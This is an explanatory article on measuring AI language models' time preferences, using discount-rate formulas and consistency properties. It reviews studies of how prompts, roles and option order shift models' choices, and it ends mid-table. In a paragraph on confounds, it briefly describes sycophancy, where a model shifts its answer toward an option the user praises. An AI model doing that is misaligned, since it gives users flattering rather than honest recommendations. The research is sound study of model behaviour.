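# How time preferences in language models shift across the turns of a conversation or agent task

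## What is a time preference in a language model?

Time preference is the weight a chooser gives to an outcome depending on when it occurs. Suppose a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, finds a fault in a company's billing software. It can patch the fault in five minutes so that today's invoices go out, or it can spend two hours rebuilding the part that failed, which delays the invoices but spares the company's engineers several days of repairs over the next year. An agent that always patches seems to give next year less weight than one that always rebuilds. A company using such an agent would want to know which kind it has, and whether an agent that rebuilds at first still does so forty messages later.

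Economists call a decision like this an intertemporal choice. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a survey of research on people, uses the term for any decision that trades off costs and benefits at different times. Researchers who test language models mostly use a narrower form, a choice between a smaller reward sooner and a larger reward later.

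A single choice is weak evidence of the reason behind it. The agent might patch the billing software because the user asked for something quick, because a rebuild could go wrong, or because the company may have replaced the software by next year. Frederick and colleagues therefore distinguish "time discounting", which covers every reason for caring less about a future consequence, including uncertainty, from "time preference", which is only the preference for a benefit now over the same benefit later. Nobody knows how to measure benefit to a language model, so research on models needs a definition based on behaviour. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) define temporal preference as the extent to which the timing of an outcome changes the value an agent places on it, and they infer it from choices. Under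 this definition, a good test has to hold the other reasons for a choice (risk, effort, instructions) as constant as possible.

### How delay reduces value

In 1834, the economist John Rae explained saving by a mixture of concern for one's heirs, self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the pull of immediate pleasure. Paul Samuelson replaced these with a single number in 1937, though he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave as his formula requires. According to Frederick and colleagues, economists adopted the formula anyway, largely because it was simple and resembled the familiar one for compound interest. A single number is also attractive for research on language models because researchers can use it to compare two models, or the beginning and end of one conversation.

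The general scheme is short. The value of an option is its amount multiplied by a weight that falls with delay, and the chooser takes the option with the higher value. A reward available at once has a weight of 1. For an amount A that arrives after a delay D, the two most familiar versions are:

- exponential: V = A·exp(−kD)
- hyperbolic: V = A/(1 + kD)

V is the value now, and k is the discount rate, the number that says how fast value falls with delay. A higher k means less patience. The unit matters, and here k is a rate per day. (Notation varies. Frederick and colleagues write the rate as ρ and use k to count periods of delay, which is a trap for anyone moving between papers.)

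Suppose that k is 0.01 a day and the reward is $100 in 30 days. The exponential formula gives 100·exp(−0.3), or $74.08. The hyperbolic formula gives 100/1.3, or $76.92. At this delay the difference hardly matters, but it grows:

| Delay of the $100 | Exponential value now | Hyperbolic value now |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $93.24 | $93.46 |
| 30 days | $74.08 | $76.92 |
| 180 days | $16.53 | $35.71 |
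| 365 days | $2.60 | $21.51 |

Under the exponential formula, the reward loses the same fraction of its remaining value, about 1%, with every extra day of delay. Under the hyperbolic formula, the loss per extra day is k/(1 + kD), which starts at 1% and falls to about 0.8% at 30 days and about 0.2% after a year. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2016) point out in *Measuring Time Preferences* that, if the weight depends only on the length of the delay, the exponential formula is the only one under which a chooser makes the same trade-off between two dates no matter when it decides, and that a hyperbolic chooser can reverse its choice as both rewards come closer. Researchers usually fit the hyperbolic formula to people, but according to Rios-Sialer and colleagues, it is still an open question whether it also fits language models.

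### From choices to a discount rate

Nobody can observe k directly. Researchers infer it from an indifference point, the amount at which a chooser picks the sooner and the later option equally often. Suppose that a chooser is indifferent between $50 now and $65 in 30 days. The two options then have the same value, so 50 = 65/(1 + 30k), and

k = (65/50 − 1)/30 = 0.010 a day.

With the exponential formula, the same indifference point gives k = ln(65/50)/30, or about 0.0087 a day. The chooser's patience hasn't changed, so a value of k can be interpreted only if we know which formula produced it.

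Rios-Sialer and colleagues found the indifference point by fixing the immediate amount and the delay and varying the later amount. They narrowed the range after each answer, for up to 20 steps, until they reached the amount at which the model's choice flipped. If a model still took the immediate payment when the later one was twenty times as large, they recorded no indifference point for that item. They had the models always output the most probable next word, so the same question always got the same answer. Most deployed chatbots instead draw each word at random from the probable ones. To test a model that way, a researcher has to repeat every question many times and look for the amount at which the answers split evenly.

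A quicker method uses a fixed list of questions. The best-known list is the 27-item questionnaire that Kirby, Petry and Bickel (1999) gave to 56 people addicted to heroin and 60 others in *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls*. Each item offers a choice between $11 to $80 now and $25 to $85 after a week to six months. The items form nine groups of three, and a person with a given group's k would be indifferent between the two options in each of its items. *Perceived food palatability, blood glucose level and future discounting* gives the examples "$19 now or $25 in 53 days" and "$55 now or $75 in 61 days", which both correspond to a k of about 0.006. The scorer then assigns the k that agrees with the most answers.

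The questionnaire is coarser than a search for the indifference point, because it can only place a chooser between two neighbouring groups. A small change in k between two points in a conversation could leave all 27 answers unchanged.

### What "preference" means here

Participants in the 1999 study had a one-in-six chance of winning a reward they had chosen. A language model gets no money and does not wait the 30 days. The lack of real payment may not matter much for people. *Differential relationships between discount rates and health behaviors*, a study of college students, cites earlier research in which people discounted real and hypothetical rewards at similar rates. But those people had all spent money and waited for things, so the finding gives no reason to think that a model's answers about hypothetical money match what it would do on a real task.

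Even in people, questions about money measure time preference imperfectly. Someone who takes $50 today can save it, and someone who waits for $65 can borrow in the meantime, so people need not spend the money when they receive it. Cohen and colleagues conclude that such choices depend partly on things other than time preference. They also report that measures of time preference in almost all cases explain less than 5% of the variation between people in economic behaviour that involves trade-offs over time. It would therefore be rash to predict from a model's k for dollars whether a coding agent will patch or rebuild.

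A further complication is that a model's answers could reproduce what its training text contains about human impatience. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) includes a chatbot's explanation of how it had made a series of choices between two payments. One payment fell from 20 cents to 13 over the series, while the other stayed at 20 cents in four weeks. The chatbot said that it had no personal preferences and no use for money, that it had recognised a classic experiment on discount rates, and that it had estimated where a typical human would switch. This explanation illustrates the possibility, but it is generated text and may not describe the computation that produced the choices.

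For these reasons, "preference" here means only a pattern of choice. A model that reliably takes $65 in 30 days over $50 now prefers the later reward in this sense, whether or not anything in it resembles wanting. Its preference has shifted if its pattern of choice differs between two points in a conversation.

A preference in this sense also differs from a time horizon, which Rios-Sialer and colleagues define as the future moment at which someone judges the outcomes of a decision. In one of their examples, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model from Alibaba, chose $500,000 in 10 years over $20,000 in 6 months. When the researchers added a sentence that set a time horizon of 8 months, it chose the $20,000. The model need not have become less patient, because an investment that pays out in 10 years is useless to someone who needs the money within 8 months. A deadline that a user mentions halfway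 through a conversation could have the same effect.

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, uses "time horizon" to mean the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This is unrelated to time preference, because a model could complete tasks that take people a whole day and still always choose a smaller, sooner reward over a larger, later one.

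### Turns, steps and context

A conversation with a chatbot is a series of separate calls to the model, though it looks continuous to the user. When the user sends a message, the chat program adds it to the end of the conversation so far and passes the whole text to the model. The model produces its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its context is all the text available to it at each step. The call ends when the reply is complete, and the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set by training, remain unchanged. For the next message, the program sends the text again, one exchange longer.

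The model keeps no state from one call to the next except what the context contains. This is true even when providers store intermediate results to avoid computing them twice, as they often do, because those results depend only on text in the context. It is also true of products with a "memory" feature, which save notes about the user and insert them into the context of later conversations.

This limits what a shift in time preference can be. A model might take the $65 in 30 days at the start of a conversation but the $50 now at the fortieth message, even though the provider has changed neither the model nor its settings. If the program draws tokens at random, the difference may be due to chance, which an experimenter can check by repeating the question. Otherwise the cause must be in the context. By the fortieth message, the context might contain a user's complaint about a tight budget,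 the model's own earlier choices, or a lot of unrelated text. The experimenter can add or remove any of these and ask the question again, which is much harder to do with a person's memory.

A turn is one user message and the model's reply. Agent tasks require a smaller unit because a lot can happen between user messages. An agent program gives the model a task and a list of available actions. The model outputs an action, such as running the software's tests, and the program carries it out, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This cycle, called the agent loop, continues until the model outputs a final answer or the program stops it. A step is one action and the result the environment returns. The billing repair might take one turn and eighty steps, and at many of those steps the agent could abandon the rebuild and settle for the patch. Many agent programs also shorten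 or summarise the older parts of the context when it gets too long, so a plan the agent wrote at step 3 may be gone, or reduced to an outline, by step 80.

Most measurements of time preference in models come from single-turn tests, in which the researcher asks the model a question with no earlier conversation in its context. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used such tests, and they list multi-turn conversations and agent tasks among the main directions for future research.

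### Looking inside the model

When a model's parameters are public, researchers can examine its computation as well as its choices. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which does a similar calculation with its own parameters. Activations are the numbers it computes along the way. The residual stream is the running list at each token's position. Each layer reads this list and adds its own result to it. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 has 36 layers, and its residual stream holds 2,560 numbers per token.

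A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept in a model's activations. It multiplies each activation value by a fixed coefficient, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. To build one for time preference, a researcher collects the model's activations on texts that express long-term choices and texts that express immediate ones, then fits the coefficients that best separate the two groups.

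Steering means adding a chosen vector (a list of numbers of the same length) to a model's activations in order to change its behaviour. Rios-Sialer and colleagues took the average activations for 300 long-term choices, subtracted the average for the 300 matching immediate choices, and scaled the difference to length 1. They then added a multiple of this vector v to the residual stream h while the model was running:

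h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. A positive α pushes towards the long-term option and a negative α towards the immediate one.

Their probe read the distinction best at layer 26, but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. A probe can evidently read a concept well at a layer where changing that concept has little effect on the model's behavior. A change in the probe's reading during a conversation is therefore weaker evidence of a shift in time preference than a change in the model's choices.

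## When does a changed choice mean a changed preference?

A model's choices can change between two points in a conversation while its discount rate stays the same. The payments may have come closer, the user may have mentioned a new fact, or the researcher may have asked the question differently. Economists face the same problem with people and deal with it by separating three properties that are easy to lump together as "consistency".

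### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Suppose that a researcher offers someone a choice between $50 and $80, where the $80 always arrives 30 days after the $50. The researcher asks three questions:

- the near question, asked today: $50 today or $80 in 30 days?
- the distant question, also asked today: $50 in 60 days or $80 in 90 days?
- the repeat question, asked 60 days from now: $50 today or $80 in 30 days?

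The repeat question has the same wording as the near question, but its two payments and their dates are the same as in the distant question.

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, defines the three properties by comparing choices in this way. Preferences are stationary if choices made at any one moment depend only on the amounts and the gap between the two dates. The near and distant questions must then get the same answer, because the gap is 30 days in both. Preferences are time-invariant if the choice depends on delays counted from the moment of choosing, whatever the calendar date, so the near and repeat questions must get the same answer. Preferences are time-consistent if the choice between two dated payments stays the same no matter when the chooser makes it, so the distant and repeat questions must get the same answer.

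Any two of these properties imply the third. If the near answer matches both the distant answer and the repeat answer, then the distant and repeat answers match each other, and the same reasoning applies to the other pairs. Halevy proves this for all amounts and dates. So a person who plans to wait for the $80 and later takes the $50 must have violated stationarity, by treating near and distant payments differently, or time invariance, by changing their answer to the near question in the meantime, or both.

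A change of preference here means a different pattern of choice at two points in time, and only a violation of time invariance counts as one. Even then, something other than the discount rate may have caused the change.

### A reversal with a constant discount rate

A chooser who follows the hyperbolic formula with a k of 0.05 a day values the $50 at 50/(1 + 0.05d) when it is d days away. The $80 arrives 30 days later, so its value is 80/(1 + 0.05(d + 30)). The table shows both values as the payments approach.

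| Days until the $50 | Value of the $50 | Value of the $80 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $12.50 | $14.55 | $80 |
| 45 | $15.38 | $16.84 | $80 |
| 30 | $20.00 | $20.00 | either |
| 15 | $28.57 | $24.62 | $50 |
| 0 | $50.00 | $32.00 | $50 |

The chooser plans to wait for the $80, becomes indifferent when the $50 is 30 days away, and takes the $50 when it is due. Neither k nor the formula has changed. The choice changes because the last 30 days of waiting for the $80 reduce its value by a larger proportion when they start today than when they start in 60 days.

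According to Cohen and colleagues, *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956) was the first paper to model such a person as a series of selves, each of which controls one period and disagrees with the others about the best plan. For an exponential chooser with a constant k, the delay common to both payments cancels out, so at every distance it takes the $80 if k is below about 0.0157 a day and the $50 if k is higher.

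But an exponential chooser can also break a plan if k changes, as Frederick and colleagues point out. Suppose k is 0.01 a day when the chooser makes the plan. At that rate, the $80 will be worth 80·exp(−0.3), or $59.27, on the day the $50 is due, so the chooser plans to wait. If k has risen to 0.02 by that day, the $80 is worth only $43.90, and the chooser takes the $50.

The hyperbolic chooser and this exponential one made the same choices, since each planned to wait and then didn't. To tell them apart, a researcher could ask on day 60 whether they would prefer $50 in another 60 days or $80 in another 90. The hyperbolic chooser would again prefer the $80, but the exponential chooser, whose k has doubled, would now prefer the $50 however far away both payments were.

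Most of the classic evidence of reversals in people comes from studies that asked about the near and distant future in the same sitting. Frederick and colleagues note that researchers seem to have assumed the same people would also switch if asked again later, which follows only if their preferences are time-invariant.

Halevy tested this assumption by asking all three kinds of question. First-year students at the University of British Columbia chose between $100 and an amount from $99 to $110 a week later. They did this once with the $100 available immediately and once with it four weeks away. Four weeks later, they chose again between an immediate $100 and a payment the following week. Halevy compared the amounts at which each student switched to the later payment and sorted 117 students by which properties their choices satisfied:

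| Properties satisfied | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 | 35% |
| Stationarity only | 25 | 21% |
| Time consistency only | 15 | 13% |
| Time invariance only | 12 | 10% |
| None | 24 | 21% |

Sixty-one students were time-inconsistent. A hyperbolic chooser with a constant k would satisfy only time invariance, and would be more impatient about the immediate payment than about the distant one. Only 3 of the 61 fit this pattern, and the count stayed at 3 when Halevy ignored differences of $1. Another 25 had stationary preferences that changed over the four weeks. The average amount students required to wait a week rose from $103.68 to $104.92.

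Experiments that use money may understate how often people reverse their choices, because people need not spend money on the day they receive it. Cohen and colleagues describe an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998) in which people chose an unhealthy snack 51% of the time when they would eat it a week later, and 83% of the time when they could eat it at once. Still, Halevy's results are a good reason not to assume that a reversal comes from hyperbolic discounting. The same caution applies to language models. If a model answers the near and distant questions differently in single-turn tests, its preferences are not stationary, but we can't infer from this how it would answer the near question forty messages later.

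### Other causes of a changed answer

New information about risk can look exactly like a change in k. The earlier exponential chooser, with a k of 0.01, values $80 in 30 days at $59.27 and prefers it to $50 now. If it learns that the payer has about a 1% chance of going bankrupt on any given day, the payment has only about a 74% chance of arriving. Its value falls to 80·exp(−0.6), or $43.90, and the chooser takes the $50 instead. A k of 0.02 would produce the same value, so no set of choices involving this payer could separate the two explanations. To separate them, the researcher has to ask about a different payer with no risk of bankruptcy. The chooser will still take the sooner payment if k has doubled, but it will go back to the later one if the bankruptcy risk caused the change.

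Risk can affect people's choices even when a researcher wants to study only delay. Frederick and colleagues report an experiment by Keren and Roelofsma (1995) in which 82% of participants preferred 100 florins immediately to 110 florins in a month. When each payment had only a 50% chance of arriving, 39% preferred the immediate one. Presumably the immediate payment had appealed to people partly because it was certain.

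Trust can have a similar effect. Halevy suggests that some students doubted at first that the experimenter would pay them later, but were willing to wait an extra week for a payment that was already four weeks away. If they were still willing to wait the extra week when the four weeks were up, they would have violated stationarity and time invariance while keeping to their plan. In a conversation with a model, a user's remark that a client often pays late could have the same effect.

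A changed need for money is harder to separate from a changed preference, because it affects choices about money from any payer. Krupka and Stephens (2013) examined repeated choices by 1,194 people between 1972 and 1974. People required less extra money for waiting when their household finances improved. Krupka and Stephens attribute the changes over the period to finances and inflation rather than to time preference. Researchers can help separate the two explanations by asking about something other than money. Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) found that the extra weight low-income people gave to immediate payments differed before and after payday, but found no significant difference in the same people's choices about work. If a user mentions a tight budget and the model then favours immediate cash, a researcher could check whether the model has also become less patient about something like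 the timing of software repairs. If it hasn't, the budget is a likelier explanation than a changed preference.

The effect of a new deadline is easier to recognise, because it rules out payments that arrive too late but gives no reason to treat earlier ones differently. Suppose a model follows the hyperbolic formula with a k of 0.01, and a researcher finds the later amount it considers equal to $50 now. The table shows how that amount would change if k doubled, if a 1% daily risk of non-payment appeared, or if the user needed the money within 60 days.

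| Delay | Original amount | k doubles | 1% daily risk | 60-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $53.50 | $57.00 | $57.38 | $53.50 |
| 30 days | $65.00 | $80.00 | $87.74 | $65.00 |
| 180 days | $140.00 | $230.00 | $846.95 | no amount is enough |

A doubled k and a 1% risk have almost the same effect at 7 days but very different effects at 180 days. (This is true only because the model in the example is hyperbolic. For an exponential chooser, a constant risk has the same effect as a higher k at every delay.) A researcher who measures several delays is therefore much more likely to identify the cause than one who repeats a single question. The amounts must also stay the same, because people discount small sums more steeply than large ones. In a study by Thaler (1981) that Frederick and colleagues cite, people were on average indifferent between $15 now and $60 in a year, and between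 $3,000 now and $4,000 in a year.

If a user asks a model to play a gambler who needs cash tonight, its answers may reflect how it represents such a person. All of its indifference points might then move as they would if k had risen, so measuring several delays would not distinguish the role's effect from a changed preference. A better test is to tell the model to drop the role and ask the question again. If the old answers return, the role was probably responsible. If they don't, the earlier role-play may still be influencing the answers, or something else in the context may have changed them.

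Models also sometimes shift their answers towards an opinion the user has expressed, which researchers call sycophancy. A researcher could check for this by keeping the facts of a conversation fixed and changing only which option the user praises. If the model chooses the sooner payment when the user praises it, and the later payment when the user praises that instead, its answers depend on the user's opinion.

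A model's tendency to agree with its earlier answers can hide a real change in preference. Halevy did not let students see their original answers when they chose again, because seeing them might have led the students to repeat themselves. In an ordinary conversation, the model's earlier answers remain in its context. If it chooses the $80 at the first message and again at the fortieth, it may be repeating itself. A researcher can test this by deleting the first question and answer from a copy of the conversation and asking again.

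Earlier questions can influence later answers even when the chooser isn't trying to be consistent. Frederick and colleagues note that people are more likely to choose $120 next year over $100 now if they have just considered $103 next year than if they have just considered $140. Researchers should therefore vary the order of the questions. A model might also favour whichever option comes first, so researchers should ask each question with the options in both orders. If the model always picks the first option, its choice between $50 and $80 will change when the two are swapped.

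Finally, some differences are noise. Cohen and colleagues report a study by Wölbert and Riedl (2013) in which people's measured patience correlated at about 0.8 with a second measurement in the same session and about 0.6 with one in a later session. So people give somewhat different answers even when they have had no time to change. If a model draws its words at random, the researcher needs to know how much its answers vary at one point in a conversation before comparing two points.

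### Three kinds of time

Halevy's definitions assume that time passes between choices. Time clearly passes for a person in an experiment, but in a conversation with a language model, three different quantities could count as time.

Conversational time is the number of turns, or the number of steps in an agent task. Stated calendar time consists of the dates and delays given in the context, such as "today is 1 March" or "the payment arrives in 30 days". Real elapsed time is what a clock would measure. The three can vary independently. A user might send forty messages in ten minutes, or wait three months between one message and the next.

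Only the context carries over from one call to the next, so a three-month break between messages affects the model's answer no more than a three-second one, unless the user or the chat program adds a date. Forty turns lengthen the context, but they can all happen on the same day, so $50 that was 60 days away at the first message may still be 60 days away at the fortieth.

The reversal in the worked example therefore cannot explain why a model answers differently when asked the same question, with the same delays, later in a conversation. Under the hyperbolic formula, a choice between $50 today and $80 in 30 days depends only on those numbers and on k, not on how many messages came in between. To reproduce the reversal in a conversation, someone would have to tell the model that 60 days had passed. A researcher can also test the reversal without a conversation, by asking the near and distant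 questions separately.

The wording of the delay also affects which property a repeated question tests. If a researcher asks about "$80 in 30 days" again at a later stated date, the payment date moves later too, and the comparison tests time invariance. If the question says "$80 on 31 March", the payment date stays the same, and the comparison tests time consistency. Switching between the wordings would confuse the two tests and may itself affect patience. Cohen and colleagues cite research by Read and others (2005) in which people chose more patiently when they saw calendar dates instead of delays.

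Agent tasks are more complicated because the remaining delay often shrinks as the agent works. In the billing example, the rebuild takes two hours. Nearly all of that remains at step 3, but by step 70 the agent may be ten minutes from finishing. An agent that would have chosen the patch at the start could sensibly continue the rebuild at step 70 with the same k, because the benefit is much closer. A researcher has to record how much work remains at each step before interpreting either choice.

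This is also why theories of human waiting don't transfer directly to models. Cohen and colleagues discuss Walter Mischel's marshmallow experiments, in which children aged 3 to 5 could take a less preferred treat at any time or wait for a better one until the experimenter came back. The experimenter returned after 15 minutes, but the children did not know how long the wait would be. A child who gave up after several minutes might have found waiting unpleasant or, as McGuire and Kable (2013) suggested, might have concluded from the time already spent that the experimenter would be gone much longer. Both explanations require the child to notice time passing. A model can infer a longer wait from timestamps or repeated "still waiting" messages, but not from a silent gap between two calls. If it gives up after twenty "still waiting" messages, the cause may be the number of messages rather than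 the time they represent.

### When a shift is a fault

Some violations of these properties are reasonable. Suppose the company's invoices must go out today because the month is ending, but invoices can wait a few hours in the middle of next month. A good agent would choose the patch today. If asked today about a similar fault in the middle of next month, it would choose the rebuild, and it would still choose the rebuild when that day came. Its choices violate stationarity and time invariance, but it keeps to its plan and serves the company well on both days. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that time consistency has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none.

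A time-consistent agent can also change its choice when it learns new facts. Cohen and colleagues explain that in the standard economic model, a person's plan covers what to do in different circumstances. Someone who spends more than expected because of a medical bill is still following the plan, because it allowed for such shocks. Similarly, a coding agent is right to abandon the rebuild if it learns that the company will replace the billing software next week. Sticking to its original choice would waste another hour and a half of the company's time.

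The case for calling a shift a fault is stronger when nothing relevant has changed. If forty messages about an unrelated spreadsheet make a model recommend $50 now instead of $80 in 30 days, the user has gained no reason to be less patient. The same is true if reordering the options changes the recommendation. People sometimes regard their own reversals as faults, and some accept restrictions to prevent them. In a study in the Philippines by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), about a quarter of the people who were offered a savings account with restricted access put money into it, although it paid the same interest as an ordinary account. But Frederick and colleagues warn against treating every departure from the standard model as a mistake, because the people concerned often don't see it as one.

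An assistant's recommendations should usually be judged against the user's situation and wishes rather than the model's own earlier answers. A user who says that the rent is due tomorrow has given the model a good reason to recommend the $50. The size of the change matters as well as its direction. With an exponential discount rate k of 0.01 a day, a user should want at least $67.49 in 30 days instead of $50 now. If a 1% daily risk of non-payment appears, that figure should rise to $91.11. A model that still recommended $70 in 30 days would be underreacting to the risk, and one that rejected $200 would be overreacting by far.

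## What do single-turn tests find, and what can they miss?

Researchers need a starting value to tell whether a model's time preference shifts during a conversation. Single-turn tests should supply one, but their results conflict. Some studies describe language models as far less patient than people, and others as several times more patient.

### The first tests found impatient models

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between 1,000 "tokens" (an invented currency, not pieces of text) in one month and a larger number later. The gap between the two payments ranged from one month to three years, and the interest for waiting ranged from 5% to 200% a year. At 100% interest and a gap of one year, for example, the choice was between 1,000 tokens in one month and 2,000 in thirteen months. They asked 63 such questions in 22 languages,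 100 times each for GPT-3.5 and 10 times each for GPT-4, and swapped the order of the options half the time.

GPT-3.5 chose the later payment 22% of the time and GPT-4 16%. Raising the interest from 5% to 200% hardly changed how often GPT-3.5 chose the later payment, although the model responded to amounts when both payments arrived on the same date. It seems to have compared the dates first and considered the amounts only if the dates were equal. No discount rate can describe this behavior, because under any discounting formula a later payment becomes more attractive as it grows.

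GPT-4 did respond to the interest, so Goli and Singh could estimate a rate for it. They used an exponential formula with a yearly discount rate δ and a delay of d months, and allowed for some randomness in the choices:

- V = r/(1 + δ)^(d/12)
- probability of choosing the sooner payment = Vₛ^(1/μ) / (Vₛ^(1/μ) + Vₗ^(1/μ))

Here r is the amount, Vₛ and Vₗ are the values of the sooner and the later payment, and μ measures noise. When μ is close to zero, the model always takes the option with the higher value, and when μ is very large, it picks each option about half the time. A model that takes the sooner payment more often at the fortieth message than at the first could therefore have a higher δ or just a different μ. A researcher would need questions at several interest rates to tell which had changed.

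GPT-4's δ was above 1 in every language, while the human studies that Goli and Singh cite all found rates below 1. When they replaced the tokens with US dollars and asked in English, δ was 1.188, so a dollar in a year was worth about 46 cents now. Human studies in dollars had found rates between 0.04 and 0.3. But GPT-4's choices depended heavily on the wording. It took the later payment 29% of the time in Malay and 4.9% of the time in Russian. Asking it to reason step by step before choosing raised the overall figure from 16% to 34.5%.

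### Twenty cents in four weeks

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* tested how far a prompt can move a model's choices. Each of its eight questions offered a choice between 20 cents in four weeks and a payment in one week, which shrank by a cent with each question. Before the questions, the researchers gave each of 12 models a sentence of context. One sentence gave the model the role of a finance minister, another placed it in a national disaster, and two others told it to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented".

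The researchers converted the answers into discount factors. A discount factor is the share of a payment's value that remains when the payment is delayed, so a more patient chooser has a higher one. In this test the factors ran from 0.62 to 0.95, and 0.95 corresponds to giving up 19 cents in one week for 20 cents in four weeks. The study's main measure, the manipulability of time orientation, is the average factor under the future-oriented instruction minus the average under the present-oriented one, so it can't exceed 0.33.

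Only two models, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, came close to that maximum. GPT-4o and some others became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial.

A model giving the same answer each time is weak evidence here that its preference hasn't changed, because the scale is coarse. Anyone with a yearly discount rate below about 144% should choose 20 cents in four weeks over 19 cents in one week, so a model whose rate rose from 10% to 140% would give the same answer before and after.

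The researchers put all eight questions into a single prompt and asked only for the number of the question at which the model would first switch to the later payment. Because the model gave one answer for all eight, the test can't show whether its preference changed from one question to the next. The format also hides inconsistency, since a model that reports a single switching point can't reject 17 cents in favour of the later payment and then accept 16. The study's token counts suggest that no conversation built up between requests either. Requests averaged about 345 tokens whether a model received 464 or 676 of them, and in a growing conversation the average would have risen with the number of requests.

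### One model, two instruments

The results of Rios-Sialer and colleagues seem to reverse those of Goli and Singh. On the 27-item questionnaire, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B had a discount rate (k) of 0.0025 a day. The larger Qwen3-8B, a Claude model and a Gemini model each had a k of 0.0016. People without an addiction in the original heroin study had a k of about 0.013, roughly five to eight times the models' rates.

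The researchers then searched for Qwen3-4B's indifference points on the same 27 items. The median k was now 0.018 and the mean was 0.076. On this measure, the model was less patient than the human controls.

The two instruments disagree on Qwen3-4B because its k varied enormously from item to item, up to 0.657, and the questionnaire reports only the one value that fits the most answers. They would roughly agree if the model followed the hyperbolic formula with a single k. The problem is worse for Qwen3-8B, because the search found an indifference point for only 8 of the 27 items and the average k describes only those. Comparing such an average at two points in a conversation would be risky, since it could change just because different items yielded an indifference point.

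Asking for written reasoning before the answer had different effects on the two Qwen models. With Qwen3-4B, the number of items with an indifference point fell from 26 to 10, because the model kept choosing the immediate payment however large the later one became. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, and its written reasoning gave a stock phrase about immediate access to money. With Qwen3-8B, the number rose from 8 to 12.

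Rios-Sialer and colleagues also report that written reasoning made the 8B model "paradoxically patient", but only when they told it to answer as a person with a heroin addiction. It then chose the later payment on 22 of the 27 original items and wrote about recovery and self-control. On one item it was willing to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once. Without the role, reasoning barely changed its mean k, from 0.084 to 0.086.

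The reasons models write are also a poor guide to their choices. In one case, Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then chose $280 in 19 days. It also gave nearly the same argument for immediate payment at $924 and at $925, but chose the immediate payment at $924 and the later one at $925.

### A choice with a right answer

k has no correct value, so an unusual value doesn't show that a model made a mistake. Rios-Sialer and colleagues therefore built a second test in which some questions do have a correct answer. The model had to choose between $20,000 in 6 months and a larger sum in 10 years ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000). Most prompts also told it to pick the option with the greatest benefit within a stated time horizon. If that horizon is 1, 2 or 5 years, only the 6-month option pays out in time, so a model should choose it however patient it is.

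The researchers tested 30 models on 960 prompts, one for each combination of ten horizon conditions (nine deadlines and no deadline), three amounts for the later option, two orders of the options, two ways of labelling them and eight descriptions of the situation.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model that most of their work focuses on, chose the impossible 10-year option 47% to 53% of the time when the deadline was 1 to 5 years away. It was almost always picking whichever option came first, not guessing. When the researchers swapped only the order of the two options, it chose the same option in at most 6% of cases. The original Qwen3-4B depended less on the order but favored the larger sum, choosing the impossible option 82% of the time with a 2-year deadline and 92% of the time with a 5-year one.

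Several much larger models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models used a fixed cutoff rather than reasoning about the deadline, because they almost never chose the later option when the deadline was under 10 years and almost always chose it at exactly 10. But the later option always paid out in 10 years, so a model that reasoned perfectly would also switch there. Separating the two explanations would require changing the payout date to, say, 7 years and checking whether the switch moved with it. The results for deadlines of 20 and 50 years, when both options can pay, are better evidence of a shortcut, because the smaller Claude models' choices began to depend on which option was presented first.

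The order of the options also mattered to some of the capable models when there was no deadline at all:

| Model | Chose the later payment when it was listed second | Chose it when it was listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly chose whichever option came second. It chose the later payment 62% of the time overall, but this isn't good evidence of a mild preference for waiting. Checking for this order effect once isn't enough, because a change to the prompt can introduce it. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's choices were stable without a deadline, but adding one line about a deadline made them depend almost entirely on the order of the options. The same thing could happen if a user mentions a deadline halfway through a conversation.

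Research has found that models' attitudes to risk also depend on the prompt. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) studied twelve models in a portfolio task. They estimated preferences directly from the scores a model uses to compute the probability of each possible next token, instead of asking each question many times. This works because, as they show, the computation has the same mathematical form as a standard economic model of choice with some randomness.

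All twelve models were averse to risk, to different degrees, and they rejected options that were plainly worse than another on offer. But the estimated preferences changed with the prompt. The models' choices also violated a standard condition in economics, that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is available. The study did not measure time preference, but a later payment usually seems less certain than an immediate one, so a model whose aversion to risk changes with the prompt could easily appear to become more or less patient.

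### Why the studies disagree

Findings on whether models are more or less patient than people conflict less than they appear to. Goli and Singh report yearly exponential discount rates, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues report daily hyperbolic ones. The table converts both into the present value of $100 received in 180 days, a delay within the range of both studies.

| Chooser | Measured discount rate | Value now of $100 in 180 days |
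|---|---|---|
| People in Denmark (Harrison, Lau and Williams, 2002) | δ = 0.28 a year | $89 |
| Claude and Gemini, questionnaire | k = 0.0016 a day | $78 |
| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire | k = 0.0025 a day | $69 |
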